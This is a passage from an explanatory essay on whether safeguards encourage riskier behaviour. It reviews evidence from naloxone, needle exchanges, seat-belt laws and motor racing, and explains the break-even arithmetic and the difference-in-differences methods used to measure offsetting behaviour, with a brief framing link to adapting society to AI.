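# Whether safeguards encourage risky behaviour: evidence from drug harm reduction and its bearing on dangerous AI

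## What harm reduction is and how a safeguard could raise risk-taking

Harm reduction means measures that make an activity less damaging without requiring people to stop it. The term is used mostly in drug policy, where it covers sterile syringes, overdose antidotes, supervised drug consumption rooms, and methadone in place of heroin. *What is Harm Reduction?*, an introduction to the field by the advocacy group Harm Reduction International, counts 93 countries with needle programs and 18 with consumption rooms. *Harm Reduction and Its Role in Improving Health Outcomes*, a paper by LaBelle and Holtgrave for the Brookings Institution, also classes seat belts, airbags and bicycle helmets as harm reduction, since they protect people who continue a risky activity.

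Opponents of harm reduction argue that if a dangerous activity becomes safer, people will do more of it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that car-safety rules had this effect on drivers, and critics of needle exchange and naloxone have since argued the same about drug users. The objection also bears on societal adaptation to AI, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. Whether the objection is right is mostly an empirical question, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

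Opioids are a class of drugs, including heroin and many prescription painkillers, that relieve pain, readily cause dependence and can stop a person's breathing in an overdose. Fentanyl is an especially potent synthetic opioid. LaBelle and Holtgrave report about 103,000 American overdose deaths in the year to March 2024, nearly 71,000 of them involving synthetic opioids, mainly illicit fentanyl. Naloxone is a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose if injected or sprayed into the nose in time. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spreads between people who inject drugs when one uses a needle that still holds another's infected blood.

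### Harm reduction alongside prohibition

Prohibition means banning an activity or product and enforcing the ban against suppliers and users. *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter in a US Institute of Medicine report on tobacco, counts a policy as harm reduction if it assumes that the undesired behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total damage, including the damage from continuing. A state can do that and still arrest dealers, although political argument tends to treat prohibition and harm reduction as alternatives. The chapter accepts that tough drug bans may themselves minimise harm, because high prices and limited access hold down use, though bans also cause harm, such as overdoses from drugs of unknown purity.

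MacCoun (1998), in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction*, distinguishes three aims: fewer people doing a risky activity, each of them doing less of it, and less damage when they do it. He treats these aims as compatible. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, rank them. They think governments should minimise total harm, with cuts in drug use as "a principal means of attaining that end".

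American policy mixes support for harm reduction with restrictions on it. According to LaBelle and Holtgrave, more than 100 syringe programs operate in Michigan with state funding, but some jurisdictions in the state still class sterile syringes as drug paraphernalia, so staff and clients risk arrest. In Oklahoma, a state law shielded syringe programs from prosecution from 2021. KGOU's *More people sick or dying* (2026) cites a state estimate that 1.25 million syringes reached more than 8,800 people between 2022 and 2025. The law's protection was due to expire on July 1, 2026, and some workers told reporters that they would continue anyway. At the federal level, *White House Executive Order shifts federal approach to homelessness* (Hurley and Mattson, 2025) describes a July 2025 letter in which the federal substance-abuse agency kept funding for naloxone but refused it for syringes and smoking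 kits.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Harm Reduction Services for People Who Use Drugs* (2024), Scott Burris of Temple University called criminalization and harm reduction contradictory approaches, saying that enforcement limits and often undermines the services. The Michigan example partly supports him, since a client who fears arrest for carrying a clean syringe may not carry one. The two approaches can therefore coexist, but enforcement makes the services somewhat less effective.

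### The objection at full strength

Besides paying for heroin, a user spends time finding a seller and risks arrest and death. Having a friend with naloxone in the next room lowers the risk of death. People generally do more of something when its drawbacks shrink, and drug use is unlikely to be an exception.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) make this argument in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, an economic study of naloxone. They accept that addiction clouds judgement, but cite substantial evidence that users still respond to incentives. Drinkers buy less when alcohol taxes rise, and marijuana users cut back after a short delay when marijuana taxes rise. When Australia's heroin supply collapsed and the price rose sharply, existing users reduced their consumption for the long term. If prices affect how much dependent users consume, the risk of death might too. A safeguard could increase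 drug use even if it only swayed some of the people who were close to undecided between using and not using, or between one dose and two.

This seems to have happened at least once, with filter and low-tar cigarettes, which smokers took to be safer. The Institute of Medicine concluded that these cigarettes led more people to smoke and raised the average smoker's daily consumption.

Another argument, often made alongside this one, is that a public program "sends the wrong message" because handing out syringes makes the state appear to approve of injecting, which weakens the taboo. Such a signal could affect people who never use the program, whereas a lower risk of death matters only to those who expect to benefit from it. The White House's *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025), an executive order, leans toward this argument and bars certain federal grants from going to harm-reduction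 efforts "that only facilitate illegal drug use and its attendant harm". City Journal's *Trump Is Right to Stop Funding Fentanyl Test Strips*, an opinion piece, adds that the federal government should on principle not endorse the breaking of its own laws. That is a moral position, so no finding about how drug users behave could refute it.

Economists usually classify the argument that safeguards encourage risk-taking as moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone or something else will bear part of the loss. For example, a driver whose insurer pays for a dent has less reason to avoid it. Naloxone fits this definition badly because it makes the user's loss less likely without shifting it to anyone else. R Street's *Reviewed Work*, a think tank's comment on Doleac and Mukherjee, illustrates moral hazard with drivers who take more chances in snow because they have all-wheel drive,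 but those drivers still risk being hurt in a crash. The wider term risk compensation, which means behaving more dangerously because a safeguard has made the behaviour less dangerous, fits both cases better. The choice of term has some practical importance, because insurers deal with moral hazard by making customers bear part of the loss through a deductible, and the equivalent for naloxone would be to leave some overdoses unreversed.

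### Five claims inside the objection

"People will take more risks" can mean any of the following, and a safeguard might cause one without the others.

1. More people start. Someone whom the fear of overdose or infection had kept away now tries the drug.
2. Existing users do more. They inject more often, or on more days.
3. Users choose more dangerous forms, such as a larger dose, or fentanyl where they would have taken heroin.
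4. Fewer people quit, and more of those who had quit relapse, because fear was part of what kept them off the drug.
5. Other people suffer more. Faster drivers hit pedestrians, and heavier drug users may steal to pay for the drugs.

A survey of needle exchange visitors can detect more frequent injecting, but researchers need figures on the whole population to detect whether other people started injecting because syringes seemed easy to get. Effects on quitting are even harder to detect, because people use drugs for years and most studies are shorter than that. A researcher who only counts injections will also miss a switch to a stronger drug. In the published version of *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) distinguish the amount of drug use from its riskiness, describing the concern as "increased or riskier opioid use".

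The first four claims depend on people's beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. People have no reason to change their behaviour in response to a safeguard they don't notice, and some safeguards give them little reason to take more risks even when they know about them. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a Scottish scheme in which pubs served drinks in glass that crumbled instead of shattering, so that fights did less damage. Drinkers would seem to have little reason to fight more because of the glass. Naloxone carried by a friend could more plausibly encourage risk-taking, because the user knows it is there and can rely on it when taking a larger dose.

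Another effect can look like risk compensation in the statistics. Naloxone keeps alive people who would otherwise have died, and some of them continue to use drugs. Total drug use then rises although no one has become more reckless. Doleac and Mukherjee list this as a separate channel and acknowledge that their estimates combine it with risk compensation. The distinction matters a great deal for judging whether naloxone encourages risk-taking, since the extra drug use in this case comes from people whose lives it saved, though it may not matter much to a police chief counting thefts.

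### How much extra risk-taking cancels a safeguard

The Institute of Medicine takes from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter a simple identity for the damage an activity does:

total harm = people × acts per person × harm per act

Participation is the number of people who engage in the risky behaviour, and intensity is how often and how dangerously each person does so. The two multiply, so small changes compound. If 10% more people inject drugs and each injects 10% more often, injections rise by 21%.

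Suppose that there are A acts in all and that each does harm h on average, so that total harm is A × h. A safeguard cuts harm per act by a share s, to h × (1 − s). People respond by raising the number of acts by a fraction r. Total harm is now

A × (1 + r) × h × (1 − s)

and the safeguard has achieved nothing if this equals the original A × h. That happens when (1 + r) × (1 − s) = 1, which rearranges to

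r = s / (1 − s)

A safeguard breaks even when the increase in risky acts cancels out the reduction in harm per act. If it cuts harm per act by 20%, a 25% rise in the number of acts leaves total harm unchanged. With a 50% cut, the number of acts would have to double.

Most real cases should fall short of that point, and the offset share measures how far. It is the percentage of a safeguard's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels. At 100% the whole benefit is lost, and above 100% the safeguard backfires. Suppose people carry out 1,000 acts, each with a 1% risk of death, so that 10 people die. A safeguard that halves the risk should reduce deaths to 5. But if people respond with 20% more acts, there are 1,200 acts at a 0.5% risk, and 6 people die. The safeguard saves four lives instead of five, so the offset share is 20%. In general, the offset share is the actual rise in acts divided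 by the break-even rise, which here is 20% divided by 100%.

The same 20% rise does very different things to different safeguards. The table starts each time from 1,000 acts and 10 deaths.

| Cut in harm per act | Rise in acts that cancels the gain | Deaths if acts rise by 20% | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10.8 | 180% |
| 20% | 25% | 9.6 | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 6.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 900% | 1.2 | 2% |

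Weak safeguards are therefore more likely to backfire. If a measure removes a tenth of the danger, a modest increase in risky behaviour can outweigh the benefit, but if it removes nine-tenths, only a very large increase could. A safeguard can still save many lives even when a study finds substantial risk compensation, so a rise in drug use is not enough to show that a program did harm.

Whether added risk-taking would "offset or more than offset" a safeguard's benefit, as *Drugs and Drug Policy* in Issues in Science and Technology puts it, remains open. But a weaker deterrent alone does not make a safeguard backfire. Suppose the fear of death makes up two-fifths of everything that deters a user from injecting. Halving the risk then reduces the total deterrent by a fifth, and the number of injections would have to double to cancel the gain. A one-fifth cut in price would double demand for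 some goods, but not for most. Risk homeostasis, which the Institute of Medicine describes as the extreme form of risk compensation, is the theory that people aim for a fixed level of risk and use up whatever safety they are given. If that were true of everyone, the offset share for existing users would be 100% for every safeguard, however strong.

The break-even rule also applies to bans. In *Is Prevalence an Appropriate Target for Drug Policy?*, Reuter expects that legalising drugs would lead to more use and far less harm per use. He sees no way to tell whether the number of users would rise by 50% or by 500%. If each user took as much as before, total harm would fall after a 50% rise only if harm per use fell by more than a third, and after a 500% rise only if it fell by more than five-sixths. Reuter concludes that nobody can predict total harm when the range is that wide.

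The arithmetic has limits. If users switch to a stronger drug, harm per act rises again even if the number of acts stays the same. For example, 1,000 acts at a 0.6% risk of death also lead to 6 deaths. Caulkins and Reuter point out that no common unit covers both battered children and burglaries, so the offset share has to be worked out separately for each outcome. It may be small for overdose deaths and large for theft. A total can also hide harm shifted from one person to another. If the 200 extra acts killed one bystander, the safeguard would still save three lives on balance, but the bystander's family would be right to feel that they had suffered for someone else's safety.

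The extra risk-taking may also bring benefits. A driver who speeds because the car is safer gets home sooner, and the Institute of Medicine counts the shorter journey as a benefit. People disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to drugs. Caulkins and Reuter observe that a strict utilitarian would count the user's enjoyment. On that view, the enjoyment makes up for part of the safety lost to extra drug use. They think most people would leave the enjoyment out, and addiction gives a reason to, since a dependent user's choices are weaker evidence of what is good for that user. Others hold that drug use is bad in itself, even where it harms no one. They would count a one-fifth rise in drug use as bad even if the safeguard saved four lives out of ten.

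## Car safety from 1975 and the methods for detecting riskier behaviour

### Peltzman's projection of road deaths

In 1975 Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had cancelled almost all the benefit of the federal car-safety rules from the mid to late 1960s. That would be an offset share of about 100%. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, carmakers had to give every occupant a seat belt, pad the instrument panel and install dual brakes. They also had to fit windshields that resisted penetration and steering columns that absorbed energy in a crash.

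To measure the effect of the safety rules, Peltzman projected what the death rate would have been without them, using the relationship between road deaths and economic and other conditions. The actual rate was about the same. His most confident result, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Crash tests had indicated that wearing a belt cut the risk of death by around 45%, so Peltzman looked to drivers' behaviour to explain the match, rather than concluding that the new equipment was useless. Driving faster saves time but adds risk. A belt makes any given speed less dangerous, so a driver can go faster without taking on more risk than before. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces this idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with developing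 it more fully. In the book-length version of the study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman is more cautious about behaviour than about deaths, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts change how many of them are killed, they must do so by changing how people drive. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman's claim as being that extra deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them. In a later interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled instead that the rules had led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so that the number of drivers killed stayed the same rather than falling.

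The conclusion depends on the projection of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose the projection is 50,000, that 50,000 people actually die, and that the equipment should have prevented 10% of deaths if nobody had changed how they drove. The rules then seem to have saved no one. But if 55,000 people would really have died without them, the rules saved 5,000 of an expected 5,500, and the share of the expected benefit offset by riskier driving falls from 100% to 9%.

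Critics soon argued that the projection was too unreliable to support Peltzman's conclusion. According to *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, some of his variables were arbitrary, some were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. The critique reconstructed his equations for changes over time and found them too unstable for prediction. His comparisons across places and over time also gave conflicting results for important factors. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

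In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over that period. Cars built to the standards also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Peltzman now calls his own paper "a primitive piece of work" and would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics dispute the size of drivers' response, not its existence.

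Some of the evidence against him also has a weakness, because crash records leave out drivers who did not crash. Suppose 1,000 drivers without belts have 100 crashes, in which 10 drivers die. Belts halve the risk of death in a crash, but 1,000 drivers with belts take more chances and have 200 crashes, so 10 of them also die. A researcher with only crash records will find 5 deaths per 100 crashes instead of 10 and credit belts with saving 10 lives, although just as many drivers died.

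Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, consider this flaw fatal to most research that uses police accident reports. They also reject crash tests as a guide to policy, because no one in a crash test is deciding how fast to drive. Blinded drug trials have a similar limitation, since participants do not know whether the medicine is protecting them. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, officially estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This estimate relies on a national register of fatal crashes, so the objection to police accident reports seems to apply to it too. The objection applies less to Robertson's study, because he measured deaths per mile travelled and also looked at pedestrians.

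### Seat-belt laws and the theory of constant risk

Under Peltzman's reasoning, a driver can give up part of a safety gain by driving faster and keep the rest. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis, arguing that drivers always return to their target level of risk, so a safeguard could never reduce their deaths for long.

The long-run record is hard to reconcile with a fixed target level of risk. Maheshri and Winston report that the American rate of automobile deaths fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to a fall of about 94%. Wilde's theory could still fit this record if people's targets fell over those 90 years. But if the target can move whenever the death rate does, the theory no longer predicts what effect a new safeguard will have.

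Seat-belt laws allow a sharper test, because American states passed them at different times. New York was first, in December 1984, and every state but New Hampshire had followed by the late 1990s. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses figures on belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Most of the belt-use figures came from observers counting at intersections. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on the roads each year.

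Cohen and Einav's main difficulty was that drivers choose whether to wear a belt, and are more likely to do so when the roads are dangerous. A simple comparison therefore makes belts appear to increase deaths. Needle exchange studies face a similar problem, since the programs attract people who already inject in risky ways. Cohen and Einav addressed the problem by first comparing each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as bad weather or poor roads, and then using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. The table gives their estimates of how deaths per mile change when belt use rises by 10%.

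| Method | Occupant deaths | Deaths of people outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states with each other | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use due to laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The first row seems to support Peltzman strongly, and Cohen and Einav think this error led several earlier papers to accept his theory. In the last row, belts save occupants and have no statistically significant effect on anyone else, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced the small change. Belts also had no significant effect on the number of accidents, for which data were available from 17 states over six years.

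Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with an official estimate of 5,536. They attributed the difference to how belt use was measured rather than to riskier driving. The government had inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, whereas they used roadside counts.

One of Cohen and Einav's results does point toward compensation. In states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (a "primary" law), deaths of people outside cars rose by nearly 9% in the analysis of proportional changes, but the increase disappeared in the analysis of absolute changes. Cohen and Einav thought something other than careless driving was responsible, but could not say what.

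Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and extended the data to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved to primary laws. These laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The reduction persisted four or more years after a law took effect, which counts against risk homeostasis. Their main estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, and with the longer data the puzzling increase was no longer significant. But when they gave large states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state upgraded from a weaker law to a primary one. Some drivers may therefore have compensated, though the result depends on how the data are analysed.

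Other evidence suggests that ordinary drivers do change their behaviour when the consequences of a crash change. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied the same states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance increased road deaths, which is moral hazard in the strict sense. Maheshri and Winston also cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

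### Why racing drivers compensate more

On public roads, differences in weather, traffic and law enforcement can hide a change in drivers' behaviour. Races remove much of this variation. The economist Russell Sobel explains in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that stock-car racing let him follow the same drivers on the same tracks as their cars became safer.

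Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied car races from 1972 to 1993 in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, they found that safer cars led to more accidents and more cautions (periods when officials slow the field), but drivers were still less likely to be injured. Riskier driving therefore offset some, but not all, of the reduction in driver injuries.

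Riskier driving can also endanger people other than the drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races before and after NASCAR introduced a major safety rule. They found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, who gained nothing from the rule. An offset share that counts only drivers' injuries would leave out this added danger.

Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If a 10% improvement means that each crash does 10% less harm, crashes would have to rise by 11.1% to cancel the gain, so a 3.8% rise gives an offset share of roughly 34% at most. The offset seems to have been larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response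 to Safety Regulation* found that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which means the offset share was close to 100%.

Racing drivers have better reasons than most people to trade safety for speed. They earn prizes and contracts by finishing ahead of others, so a driver who doesn't use a safer car to take corners faster will lose places to rivals who do. They also know exactly what equipment they have and can judge small changes in what the car can handle. The danger of crashing is one of the few reasons they have to slow down. Ordinary drivers also have to think about speed limits, traffic, passengers and repair bills, and they gain only a few minutes by hurrying. The racing studies are good evidence that risk compensation happens, but the share of the safety benefit it offsets is probably smaller among commuters.

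### Comparing places that adopt a policy with places that do not

Peltzman compared the United States with a projection from its own history. Most later studies of drug policy use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in places that did not. The following example uses invented figures for pedestrian deaths in two states.

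| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopts a belt law | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| State that does not | 100 | 90 | −10 |

Pedestrian deaths fell by 10 in both the state with the law and the state without it, perhaps because both had a mild winter. The difference between the two differences is zero, so the law seems to have had no effect on pedestrians. Someone who looked only at the first state might have credited the law with saving 10 pedestrians.

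This answer assumes that, without the law, deaths would have fallen by the same *number* in both states. If the mild winter instead cut deaths by the same *percentage* everywhere, deaths in the first state should also have fallen by 10%, to 180. There were 190, so the law appears to have caused 10 deaths. Whether these four numbers support Peltzman's theory therefore depends on which assumption is right. This could explain why the primary-law result in Cohen and Einav's data appeared in proportional terms but not in absolute ones.

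Both versions work only if the two states were on the same trend before the law. Suppose pedestrian deaths had been rising by 20 a year in the adopting state, where the suburbs were growing fast, and by 5 a year in the other. If those trends continue and the law has no effect, 15 deaths in the first year will still appear to be caused by it. This risk is common because legislators often act when a problem is getting worse.

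Researchers check for it with an event study, which tracks the gap between the two groups for several years before and after adoption. The gap should be steady beforehand and change only once the policy begins. Anderson and colleagues found this pattern for primary belt laws: the gap in occupant deaths was flat in the years before a law, then opened by about 5% in the year it took effect and by nearly 9% after four years or more. Cohen and Einav also tested whether rising deaths made a state more likely to pass a law, and found no sign that they did. A federal survey attributed the timing of the laws mainly to crowded legislative agendas.

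A steady gap before a law does not prove that the gap would have stayed steady without it. A state might start a campaign against speeding in the same month as its belt law, and the comparison would then include the campaign's effect in its estimate of the law's effect. It also helps to measure belt use itself, which the laws are supposed to change. Cohen and Einav found that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and weaker, "secondary" laws by about 11, so treating all the laws alike would have obscured this difference. The dates of naloxone laws are a poor measure of access to naloxone for much the same reason.

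### When early adopters serve as controls

States usually adopt a policy in different years. For a long time, researchers estimated the policy's effect with a single regression covering every state and year, which adjusts for fixed differences between states and for changes common to all of them. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that this estimate is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons, some of which use a state that adopted the policy early as the control for one that adopted it later.

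That is a problem if a policy's effect grows over time. Suppose two states each begin with 100 deaths a year, a law prevents 10 deaths in its first year and 30 in its second, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late state (law from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, deaths fall by 10 in the early state and stay level in the late one, so the comparison correctly shows that the law prevented 10 deaths. Between years 2 and 3, the late state adopts the law and its deaths fall by 10, but deaths in the early state fall by 20 because the law's effect there is still growing. Using the early state as the control implies that deaths in the late state would have fallen by 20 without the law, so the law appears to have caused 10 deaths.

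Here the standard regression gives these two comparisons equal weight and estimates an effect of exactly zero, even though the law saved lives in every state and year in which it was in force, 16.7 a year on average. Someone looking for risk compensation might wrongly conclude that people had cancelled the whole benefit by taking more risks, when nobody had changed their behaviour.

Newer methods avoid using places that already have the policy as controls. Sun and Abraham's 2021 estimator compares each group of adopters with places that never adopt, or with the last to adopt, to estimate a separate effect for each year since adoption. It then averages these estimates. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, from the same year, can also use places that have not adopted yet. In the example, a third state with 100 deaths throughout would be enough to recover the true reductions of 10 and 30 deaths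 in the early state and 10 in the late one.

Using Sun and Abraham's method reduced Anderson and colleagues' estimates of how much belt laws cut occupant deaths, from 9% to about 7% for primary laws and from nearly 4% to little more than 1% for secondary laws. The estimate for secondary laws was no longer statistically significant. Suitable comparison states were hard to find, because eight of the nine states that never passed a secondary law had passed a primary one instead. Anderson and colleagues therefore also tried shorter periods, in which they could compare states that adopted a law with states that had no belt law of any kind, and got similar results.

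### How much a null result can rule out

Researchers often report "no significant effect" on risky behaviour. This may only mean that the study was too small or too noisy to detect an effect, though readers often take it to mean that there was none. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate and covers the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes zero, the result is not significant.

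The safeguard in the earlier example cuts harm per act by 20%, so total harm would be unchanged if risky acts rose by 25%. Two hypothetical studies of this safeguard both estimate that risky acts rose by 2%.

| | Estimated rise | 95% confidence interval | Largest offset share in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise study | 2% | −30% to +34% | 136% |
| Precise study | 2% | −3% to +7% | 28% |

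Neither result is statistically significant. The imprecise study is equally compatible with a safeguard that backfires and one that makes people much more careful, so we learn very little from it. The precise study shows that people lost at most about a quarter of the benefit, which is useful to know even if the true effect is not exactly zero.

The top of the interval has to lie below the break-even rise to show that a safeguard does not backfire, and below half that rise (12.5% in this example) to show that people keep at least half of the benefit. Weak safeguards need the most precise studies because they have the lowest break-even points.

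Cohen and Einav found no significant effect of seat belt use on deaths among people outside cars, but their estimate was fairly imprecise. Their standard errors imply that a 10% increase in belt use could have had an effect anywhere between a 2.8% fall and a 2.0% rise in these deaths, compared with an estimated 1.3% fall in occupant deaths. Belt use could therefore have made careless driving a real problem without the effect being statistically significant.

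In one of Anderson and colleagues' corrected estimates, primary seat belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 7%. The interval for the change in deaths among people outside cars runs from roughly a 20% fall to a 7% rise. About six times as many occupants die as other people in these data, so deaths outside cars would have had to rise by around 45% to cancel the lives saved inside them, which is well above the top of that interval.

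This evidence does not rule out a substantial offset. Suppose that drivers became 7% more dangerous, to themselves as well as to others. Occupant deaths would still have fallen by 7% if the belts alone had cut them by about 13%, and the riskier driving would have cancelled roughly half of the benefit. A 13% cut is plausible. If belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among wearers, and a primary law raises belt use from 31% to 53%, occupant deaths should fall by 10% to 13%. But Anderson and colleagues may also have observed a smaller fall because the most careless drivers are the last to buckle up, so the law mostly reached people who were less likely to crash. The belt laws almost certainly saved lives on balance, but riskier driving could have offset anywhere from none to about half of the belts' benefit.

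## Needle exchange and the fear of more drug use, 1984 to 2004

Amsterdam opened a needle exchange in 1984, mainly to prevent hepatitis B, a liver infection that spreads easily through shared needles. By the end of 1985, the Netherlands had reported only one AIDS case among drug users, according to *Evaluation of the Needle/Syringe Exchange in Amsterdam, the Netherlands*. HIV soon became the main reason for opening programs elsewhere. American drug injectors, and the sexual partners and babies they infected, came to make up nearly a third of the country's AIDS cases. *The role of needle exchange programs in HIV prevention* reports that people shared syringes mainly because they feared arrest for carrying them.

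The first legally authorized American needle exchange began in August 1988, when a community group in Tacoma, Washington, started swapping syringes at a folding table on a sidewalk. The health department took over the funding in January 1989, and a judge declared the program legal in early 1990. This account comes from *Preventing HIV Transmission* (1995), a report by a joint panel of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine.

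In November 1990, a needle exchange van began visiting neighbourhoods with heavy drug activity in New Haven, Connecticut. Staff gave each client a made-up name, which let them track that person's visits without knowing their identity. Newcomers with no syringe to trade received one. After that, staff exchanged used syringes for new ones, one for one and at most five at a time. They also gave out condoms, bleach for cleaning needles, and information about drug treatment. Tacoma had the same one-for-one rule but no limit at its outdoor sites, and some visitors exchanged more than 1,000 syringes at once.

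Opponents objected that government syringes would signal approval of drug use. They also predicted that existing users would inject more, young people would start, and used needles would litter parks and streets. A sterile syringe reduces the risk of infection but not of overdose, addiction or arrest, so other reasons not to inject remain.

### Injecting, new users, litter and treatment

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, published the first federal review in 1993. They identified nine research projects, eight of them outside the United States. All five projects with figures on drug injecting found no increase. But the auditors had planned to count only statistically significant results, which would exclude even a large, precise study showing no change in injecting. The National Research Council panel made the same criticism.

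A University of California team completed a much larger review in the same year. The team collected 1,972 sources, visited 15 cities, scored each study from 1 to 5 and used only those with a score of 3 or more. The table gives its counts for the behaviour of exchange clients.

| Behaviour | Studies | Safer | Mixed or no change | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle sharing | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
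| Frequency of injecting | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Number of sexual partners | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choice of sexual partners | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Condom use | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The one study that found more frequent injecting had lost many of its lighter users during the study, which raises the average even if nobody injects more. Condom use is the only row in which the results tend towards greater risk. This could reflect risk compensation, if people who worried less about infected needles also worried less about sex, but five studies are too few to tell. In later figures from 1,752 clients in New York, the proportion who always used a condom with casual partners changed little, from 56% before they joined the exchange to 60% afterwards.

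The New York clients also reported injecting slightly less often, 86 times a month instead of 95. In Tacoma, 204 clients reported 155 injections a month before they joined and 152 afterwards, while injections with a borrowed or rented syringe fell from 56 to 30, or from 36% of all injections to 20%. At the lower share, clients would have had to inject roughly 83% more often than before they joined to get back to 56 injections a month with borrowed or rented syringes.

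An unpublished Chicago study, however, found that exchange users injected more often and spent more money than other users, and concluded that free needles had caused this. The panel took up the study because a senior federal health official had publicly cited unpublished research as a reason for doubt. It replied that needles cost very little compared with drugs, and that poverty might lead people both to use more drugs and to use the exchange. The objection about poverty is fair, but it also weakens favourable studies that compare exchange users with other people.

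Most researchers looked at clients' ages and how long they had injected to find out whether exchanges drew people into injecting. Across the programs that the California team reviewed, the typical client was between 33 and 41 and had injected for 7 to 20 years. In New Haven the average age of people joining stayed at 33 or 34. Under 2% of clients in Portland, Oregon, had injected for less than a year.

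Amsterdam offers better evidence, because researchers estimated the number of drug users in the whole city from how often the same people turned up in separate samples. The total did not change between 1983 and 1988, and the proportion of users under 22 fell from 14% to 3%. The proportion who injected stayed constant, even though many of the city's exchanges shared premises with methadone programs, where heroin smokers regularly met people who injected.

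The reviews found little sign that exchanges led to more discarded needles. A strict one-for-one exchange cannot add to the number of needles in circulation, though it can change where people drop them. Researchers in Baltimore surveyed a random sample of city blocks before and after an exchange opened and found no increase in discarded needles. New Haven's exchange had handed out 80,292 needles by June 1993 and taken back 78,067. The returns seem to include needles from elsewhere, and by other estimates the chance that a program needle came back was about 70%.

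Figures on treatment offer some evidence on whether safer injecting discourages quitting, but they show only that some clients wanted to stop. About a quarter of New Haven's clients asked for treatment, and the proportion who entered it rose from 15% in the first seven months to 18% by the end of 1991. Tacoma's exchange was the largest source of new methadone patients in its county in 1991 and 1992. Most programs kept no record of what happened to the people they referred. The California team found only six programs that counted referrals, which totaled 2,208.

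The National Research Council panel concluded that "well-implemented" exchanges can prevent HIV and do not increase illegal drug use, and it recommended lifting the ban on federal funding. NIH's *Interventions to Prevent HIV Risk Behaviors* (1997), a statement by a 12-member panel from outside the government, is more emphatic: "There is no longer doubt that these programs work". The NIH panel judged that most of the evidence showed no change or a decrease in drug use. It called for research into the "scattered cases" of increased use, but thought that these could not detract from the programs' importance. It did not say how many studies found an increase and how many did not, so readers cannot check how rare the increases were.

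### Evidence on HIV and hepatitis

Researchers found it easier to show that clients shared fewer needles than that fewer of them caught HIV. The California team identified 21 studies of HIV infection and rated only two as acceptable. None showed more infection among exchange users, but the team did not think the studies clearly showed a reduction either.

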